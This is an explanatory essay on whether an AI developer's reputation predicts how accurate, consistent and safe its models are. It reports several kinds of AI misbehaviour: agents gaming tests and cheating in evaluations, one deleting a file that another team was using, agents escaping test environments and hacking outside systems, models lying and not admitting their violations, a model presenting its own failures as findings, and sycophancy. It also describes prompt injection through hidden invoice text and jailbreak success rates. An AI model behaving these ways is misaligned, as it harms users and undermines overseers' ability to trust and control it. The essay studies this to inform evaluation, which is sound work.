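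Relying on the name instead of the scores weakens the inference further. Suppose reputation correlates at 0.6 with public test results and is related to invoice reading only through those results. Multiplying this by the 0.5 correlation between test results and invoice reading gives a correlation of only 0.3 between reputation and the task. A developer whose reputation is 1.5 standard deviations above average should then have a model about 0.45 standard deviations above average at invoices, with a standard deviation of 0.95 around that estimate. The bookkeeper would learn more by spending ten minutes looking up the scores.

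### Where the leading developers change places

Comparisons among the top developers are consistent with this. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. The three developers were so close that the index gave little reason to prefer one over another.

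GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 differed more on particular subjects than they did overall. Soon after Astra's release, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch AI's index by field. Astra led overall by 166 to 164, on a scale fixed by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. The ranking also varies within software. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs carried out by typing commands to a computer, the software company MindStudio puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by about 57.9% to 55.8%.

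OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. It ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

When a developer's models share a profile of strengths and weaknesses, its name is a more informative cue to which tasks they do well. Epoch AI's principal component analysis found a second, weaker pattern after removing general ability. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and office tasks but worse at video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic produced this pattern deliberately by focusing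 on agents that write software. A reputation for a particular strength may therefore be a better cue than a good general reputation, because it reflects what the developer chose to work on. However, the pattern was only borderline significant and came from models released in 2024 and 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved open problems in theoretical physics, so an old belief that Claude models are weak at mathematics could now mislead.

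Models from the same developer can also differ greatly in ability. On the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference between the two Anthropic models was more than three times the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's figures from November, Fable 5.2 again succeeded about twice as often as Opus 5.5, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Someone who knew only that a product ran on "an Anthropic model" would have missed most of the variation.

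### Real work at Epoch AI

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, which may hide differences that matter at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to avoid this in *We tried to automate Epoch* by testing six models on 11 of Epoch AI's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the requirements, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

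In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of those tasks. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

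A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the successors. The two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the graded work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

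This is the clearest case of a difference in practical work that a public score did not show, but the test is so small that the gap is uncertain. If each of the 11 tasks counted equally, doing 60 points worse on three of them would lower a model's average by about 16 points. The tasks also come from one research organisation and only partly resemble a bookkeeper's work. Still, a bookkeeper could not have predicted the gap from the developers' names, or even from their equal results on similar work a month earlier.

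### The same model under different conditions

A published score also depends on how the tester ran the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out how to succeed in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gave that model a score of 99.9%, which OpenAI reached by using an adapter, software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio points out that this isn't unfair in itself, since a finished product may preserve reasoning in the same way. But OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models that had run under less favourable conditions.

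The November results show how much the setup can change a comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. OpenAI's model is therefore almost 9 points behind under the same conditions, although a reader who compares the headline figures of 100% and 79% will think it is 21 points ahead.

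A model's accuracy also depends on how much computation it uses. Many models have several reasoning levels, which determine how long they reason before they answer, and customers often pay more for the higher levels. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed several figures on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra within hours. One change raised the cybersecurity test score listed for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said that the higher score came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell, and that it was considering restoring the lower score.

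The relevant result for the bookkeeper is the one obtained under conditions most like those of the product she would use. If an assistant runs a famous model at its cheapest setting, the record that made the model famous may not apply to the assistant.

### Knowing, guessing and citing

Accuracy can mean several things, and developers do not rank the same way on all of them. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) illustrates this for news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. According to the German broadcaster DW, they examined about 3,000 answers in 14 languages to common questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?"

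According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major errors of fact, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with around a third for the other three assistants.

Here the brand was a strong predictor. But Gemini's problems were mainly with sources, so the 76% isn't a rate of false statements. Google's reputation wouldn't have helped anyone predict the result either, because it rests largely on helping people find web pages. The figures are also more than a year old, and assistants were already improving. The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results had fallen to 37%, from 51% in a study it published in February 2025.

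Another way to divide accuracy is to separate what a model knows from its willingness to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, built the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including business, law and health. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets none for saying it doesn't know. The total runs from −100 to 100. A model that answers every question and gets half right scores 0, as does one that never answers.

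In the results that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed at the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the better total, 54 against 46, because it gave fewer wrong answers. The total is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1's total implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong and that it declined to answer or was partly right on the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, was 11%. Together with its total, that rate implies about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones.

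Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. If errors do less harm than that, Fable 5.1 is better. A student collecting ideas might prefer Fable 5.1. The bookkeeper would usually rather have an empty field than a wrong entry that she has to find later, so on this test she should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

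The pattern does not hold for all of Google's models, however. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its total was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Two Google models with similar names, released in the same series, differed by at least ten points in the share of questions they answered correctly. Argon had also tied with Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on these questions Fable 5.1's share of correct answers was at least 19 points higher, and it gave many times more wrong answers.

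### Accuracy and consistency

The scores so far are averages, but a bookkeeper also needs the same invoice to give the same result next month. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by giving each task to an agent five times. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates a customer service desk. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the rest.

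The same agent can look excellent or poor depending on how repeated runs are scored. Suppose it has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. It will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. Someone who runs the same job every week needs the second figure, but a developer advertising what its model can do will prefer the first.

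Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. A developer's reputation for increasingly capable models may therefore not indicate that its models are consistent.

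The researchers see this plateau as an industry-wide problem, so a developer's name should do little to help avoid it. The name might help more with particular parts of reliability. Claude models were better than most at matching their stated confidence to their actual success rate, which would let the bookkeeper decide which entries to check. Models also differed considerably in how well they handled reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". But Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and they warn that a different scaffold could change the results.

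On τ-bench, they recorded each time an agent broke a rule, for example by skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the old ones. For every model, from all three developers, the most common violation was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong, which is close to the bookkeeper's own work.

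## Does the name predict safe behaviour?

An accurate assistant can still do things its user would never allow. Suppose the bookkeeper's ledger and bank statement differ by $90, and she asks the assistant to reconcile them. It could search for the missing invoice, or it could invent a $90 expense to make the totals match. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, or cheating, because the system passes the check that measures success without doing the work.

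Customers rarely notice this kind of cheating, so concern for its reputation gives a developer little reason to prevent it. The developer's name could still be a valid cue if its models share training methods that make cheating rarer.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, began publishing a collection of safety results called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 20 models and 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

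*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring software, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

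A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 therefore scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If an assistant cheats at only one kind of job, the bookkeeper can do that job herself, but if it cheats occasionally at everything, she has to check all its work.

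The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Three more OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The two highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

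On this evidence, a bookkeeper who trusted the names OpenAI and Anthropic would have chosen well. The small differences among the leaders are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or almost as high as that of Google's best model. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than writing a new one, because an agent that cheats once at a job may well cheat again. But sampling error of this size can't explain the gap between 4% and 63%.

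Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings rigorous enough to cite when they release a model. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a reason to look for confirmation from testers without them, though they don't show that the results are biased.

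### Differences between and within developers

Google's results count against using a developer's name as a cue to safe behaviour. Its models differ from one another by about 55 percentage points on this measure. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, is much closer to OpenAI's best model than to Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Splitting the variance shows how much of it a developer's name could account for. The table lists seven of the 20 models. The last column ranks them from least to most cheating, and the two tied models share a rank.

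| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Rank among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 7 |

The seven rates average 14.2%, and their squared distances from that average add up to about 2,975. The developers' averages are 0.95% for OpenAI, 4.1% for Anthropic and 29.8% for Google. Replacing each model's rate with its developer's average reduces the sum to about 1,285, so differences between developers account for 1,285/2,975, or 43%, of the variation. The other 57% comes from differences between models from the same developer, nearly all of it among Google's models.

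Even meaningless labels would account for some of the variation, because the averages of small groups differ by luck. If someone assigned three labels at random to seven models, in groups of two, two and three, the labels would account for 2/6, or 33%, of the variation on average. The observed 43% is not much higher, and it depends heavily on one model. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, the developer labels account for 75%, although random labels would then account for 40% on average.

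The name predicts the models' ranks much better. By the same calculation, developers account for 91% of the variation in the last column of the table. Only four of the 210 ways to distribute the three names over the seven models separate the ranks this well. The two results differ because variance depends on squared distances, so one extreme model can dominate, whereas in ranks the step from 18.6% to 62.8% counts no more than the step from 0.8% to 1.1%.

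Which calculation is more useful depends on the decision. If the bookkeeper is choosing between two assistants, she mainly needs to know which one cheats less often, and the name is a good cue to that. If she is deciding how carefully to check the assistant she already has, she needs to know how often it cheats. She couldn't tell from the name "Google" whether to expect cheating in one run out of twelve or in more than six out of ten.

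Seven models are too few to establish how valid the name is in general, especially since they are not a random sample. They include two of the newest models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, but also a Google model from an older series. Anthropic's two models have identical rates, which makes the company look more uniform than it is. Faisal reports 14.1% for another of its models, Claude Opus 5. Adding that model would lower the developers' share only slightly, to 41%, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models would no longer all rank ahead of the Google models, because Gemini 4 Neon cheated less than Opus 5. Of the 15 possible pairings between the five OpenAI and Anthropic models and the three Google models, this would be the only one in which the Google model cheated less.

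Some of the spread may reflect changes between successive versions. A user who knows that an assistant runs on a Gemini 4 model can narrow the range to 8.0% to 19.5%, which is much more informative than the developer's name alone.

Two models from the same developer can also behave differently because of how they were trained. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on jobs with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. It also compared two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. The one trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for achieving results, cheated substantially more often.

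### Different dangers, different leaders

The bookkeeper has to worry about indirect prompt injection as well as cheating. In this kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that an assistant will read. A fraudulent supplier could use tiny print on an invoice to tell the assistant to change the bank account for future payments.

Google's models did best on Gray Swan's test of this danger. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks will succeed. That chance was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude models close behind. It was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attack had the same independent chance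 of success, about one attack in 650 would succeed against Argon and about one in six against Nemotron.

A bookkeeper who receives invoices from strangers might therefore reasonably prefer a Google model, although the cheating results favoured OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's name is a more consistent cue across the two tests, since its newest models did well on both. Open-weight models did poorly on both, so a name associated only with such models would have been a useful warning.

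The tracker also measures how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. On requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. OpenAI's models again did better, though by a smaller factor than on cheating. InternetUA adds that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a low success rate for one attempt may not mean that a model would resist a determined attacker.

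These tests measure protection against different threats. Safeguards against weapons protect the public from malicious users, resistance to prompt injection protects honest users from malicious outsiders, and a low cheating rate protects users from the agent itself. A reputation for being "the safe developer" combines all three, and a developer can earn it through work on weapons safeguards that does nothing to make its agent more reliable at keeping a ledger.

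### Cheating in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied cheating independently of Gray Swan. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that AISI had found cheating in all its capability evaluations, and that every model it had tested for this behaviour had tried to cheat.

The published analysis covers cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Hacking is allowed, but each task has limits. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside those limits or forbidden by the rules. Another AI model reviewed the records of each attempt and flagged violations. It can miss some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds.

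In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model persisted, running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, identifies the models as three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, with 475 runs each. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. The OpenAI models were older than those that led Gray Swan's ranking, and breaking into simulated systems is unlike ordinary office work, so either difference could explain the reversal. Chance could also explain it, because with five models, the two Anthropic ones would fall together at one end of the ranking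 one time in five even if the developer made no difference.

More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the details of training, including training meant to make a model behave as intended, matter a great deal. This helps explain why a developer's name might predict cheating, since a developer's models often share training methods. But a developer can change its methods between models, and customers can't tell from the name whether it has.

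The bookkeeper also can't reliably find out whether the assistant cheated by asking it. When AISI asked models about their own violations, the models did not consistently admit them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

An assistant's instructions can change its behaviour considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. When a deployer writes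 an assistant's instructions, the developer's reputation doesn't reflect their effect.

The same experiment casts doubt on some reputations for accuracy. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average with ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A developer could therefore gain a reputation for capability partly because its models are good at finding shortcuts, and a customer who relied on that reputation would be choosing models partly for behaviour she wanted to avoid.

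### Incidents and clean records

During tests in 2026, models from several leading developers entered real outside systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from environments that were supposed to be secure. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents involving their own models.

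The incidents do little to distinguish one famous developer from another. They also involved conditions that ordinary customers don't encounter. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* points out that many of the models had their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and that the public versions would almost certainly refuse to carry out similar attacks. The bookkeeper shouldn't conclude from these incidents that her assistant is likely to break into her supplier's computers.

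The incidents do show that a developer's good record can be a poor guide to what its models will do under new conditions. They also show how incomplete the public record can be. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the July attack had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

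A model may also have a clean record only because it wasn't able to do serious harm. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in 2% of the situations that offer an opportunity, and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. It causes harm in 0.02% of those situations, or one in 5,000. If its successor attempts harm just as rarely but succeeds half the time, the rate rises to 1%, or one in 100. The developer's training has become no worse, but the risk is 50 times higher, and someone who extrapolated from the older model's record would miss the increase.

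The same reasoning applies to less dramatic failures. As AISI argues, the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. An assistant that can only draft entries for approval can't pay a false invoice. If the bookkeeper later lets a newer version make payments, the developer's clean record with the drafting assistant is little evidence that this is safe.

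### Rating the company instead of the model

Some organisations rate how responsibly developers behave, which might seem a better basis for trust than general fame. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the domains closest to their own field. Each company's overall grade is the average of its domain scores.

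Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The next table compares some of these grades with cheating rates from Gray Swan's test. "Current harms" is the domain that comes closest to measuring how models behave.

| Developer | Overall grade | Grade for current harms | Cheating rates of some of its models |
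|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 4.1%, 4.1%, 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 0.8%, 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 8.0%, 18.6%, 62.8% |
| xAI | F | F | 50.9% |

The two measures rank the companies in roughly the same order. If each company is represented by its best model in the table, only Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. But four companies are little evidence, since chance alone would produce a match at least this close one time in six. Models can also behave very differently even when their developers have the same grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same overall letter grade, yet even Google's best model cheated at least seven times as often as either OpenAI model in the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than Grok 4.7, although Grok's developer, xAI, received a failing grade.

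One reason for the divergence is that the index mostly rates the company's practices. Only four of its 37 indicators are models' results on safety benchmarks. Others cover the company's legal structure, whistleblower protections, position on new laws and dealings with the military. These may matter a great deal for society, and good governance may eventually lead to safer models, but a whistleblowing policy doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving, for example by inventing a $90 expense.

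Companies rank differently in the index on current harms, which is closer to behaviour than the overall score is. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but it gets a D− on current harms and they each get a C−. The current harms grade doesn't predict every kind of behaviour either. According to InternetUA, an open-weight model from Z.ai was among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test.

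The ratings also differ from the measurements in timing and selection. The experts graded evidence from before 3 June, but some of the models in the table came out in November. Each company has one overall grade but many models, so the grade can't show how much a company's models differ from one another.

Published rules don't guarantee behaviour. The index credits Anthropic for publishing a description of how its models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It instructs Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Semafor reports that during AISI's safety testing, a Claude Mythos model nevertheless lied to people about malicious code it had written. Anthropic also has the highest grade for conduct, yet METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version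 of one benchmark. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, cites this finding in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume official reports are truthful, and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also concludes that stated commitments don't reliably predict what companies do, citing differences between the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and their companies' commercial and political conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers.

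Transparency ratings measure behaviour even less directly. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. A developer that published accurate figures showing its agents cheated in most runs could score higher than one whose agents behaved better but which published nothing.

Openness can make a developer look worse than a secretive competitor. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one discloses nine while the other discloses two. Someone who counted news reports would think the more open developer four and a half times as dangerous. MIRI cites a real disclosure by Anthropic, which found that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located and decoded the answers online. Disclosing a flaw like this is evidence of the developer's honesty, even though the flaw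 itself counts against the model.

Ratings of conduct may therefore predict what a developer will do about a flaw better than they predict whether its model has one. To find out how often an assistant invents entries, the bookkeeper needs a test of that assistant. The developer's record of disclosing unflattering results is more relevant than its latest model's cheating rate if she wants to know whether it would warn her after discovering the problem.

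## Does a reputation carry over to the next version?

Suppose the bookkeeper chose her assistant in January because she had heard good things about its developer. In June the product has the same name, but the developer may have replaced the model, rewritten its instructions or changed the software that runs it. The praise she heard was for the assistant as it was before January, but her ledger now depends on the assistant as it is in June.

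Developers announce some of these changes. Others are silent updates, which alter what a product's name delivers without clear notice to users.

### Four kinds of change behind one name

The most fundamental change is new weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. Developers almost always announce new weights with a new version number, because they want people to buy the new version. For example, when Anthropic released a new model in November 2026, it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long page of results and prices. Developers announce new weights less consistently when they keep the old name.

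A developer can also keep the weights and change the product's instructions or settings, such as how long the model reasons by default. The instructions are mostly in the system prompt, text the model receives before the user writes anything. Developers announce some of these changes, but users seldom hear about edits to a system prompt.

Serving faults are errors in the hardware and software that run a model for its users. Because they are unplanned, a developer can report them only after finding them.

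Finally, a product can route some requests to a different model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic has disclosed. Filters in Claude Fable 5.2 block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, which Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and most biology research, which Claude Opus 5 answers. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the upgrade also changed how often Fable itself answered customers. Invoices should rarely trigger either filter, but a biologist could form her opinion of Fable largely from Opus 5's answers.

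### New weights under an old name

The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including writing code and answering medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version less often reasoned step by step when asked to. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, both models did slightly better on visual puzzles in June, but their code ran less often. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had not checked whether the code that ran was correct.

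In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. They distinguished a model's capability, or what it can do, from its behaviour, or what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training that developers never repeat, but later fine-tuning can change its behaviour.

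Their most striking example was a test of identifying prime numbers, but all 500 numbers in it were prime, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

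The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the paper, whose test includes both kinds of number. If the test is split evenly between them, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the March version must have had some skill that the June version did not show. The revision answers the complaint about the choice of numbers, but it does not prove that GPT-4 had lost the skill. In October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability and concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same performance.

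The distinction matters to the bookkeeper because she may be able to restore lost accuracy by rewording her instructions. But she first has to notice that they have stopped working, and until she does, her ledger will contain the same errors whatever the cause.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and did not foresee that the new version would be noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

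OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with a different system prompt, and the old model again.

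OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company had made five major updates to the same product, GPT-4o in ChatGPT, in about a year.

The users who liked the update in testing had contributed to the mistake. A bookkeeper who guesses how to record a new machine might also prefer an assistant that accepts her guess over one that corrects her. If enough customers feel that way, an update can improve a product's reputation while making the product less reliable.

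### The same weights, but worse answers

In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, even though the company had not changed the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

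The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic status* (2025), quotes Anthropic's dates for two bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing error reached 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The problem had at first looked like normal variation. On 17 September, Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to a full technical explanation.

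A similar episode in spring 2026 involved instructions and settings as well as a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its tool for writing software, to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. On 26 March it introduced an efficiency measure that should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions under 25 words and final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. One of its tests later showed that this instruction reduced performance by 3%.

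The table shows what someone using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would have had at each point.

| Period in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Reasoning repeatedly lost after an idle hour? | Word limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
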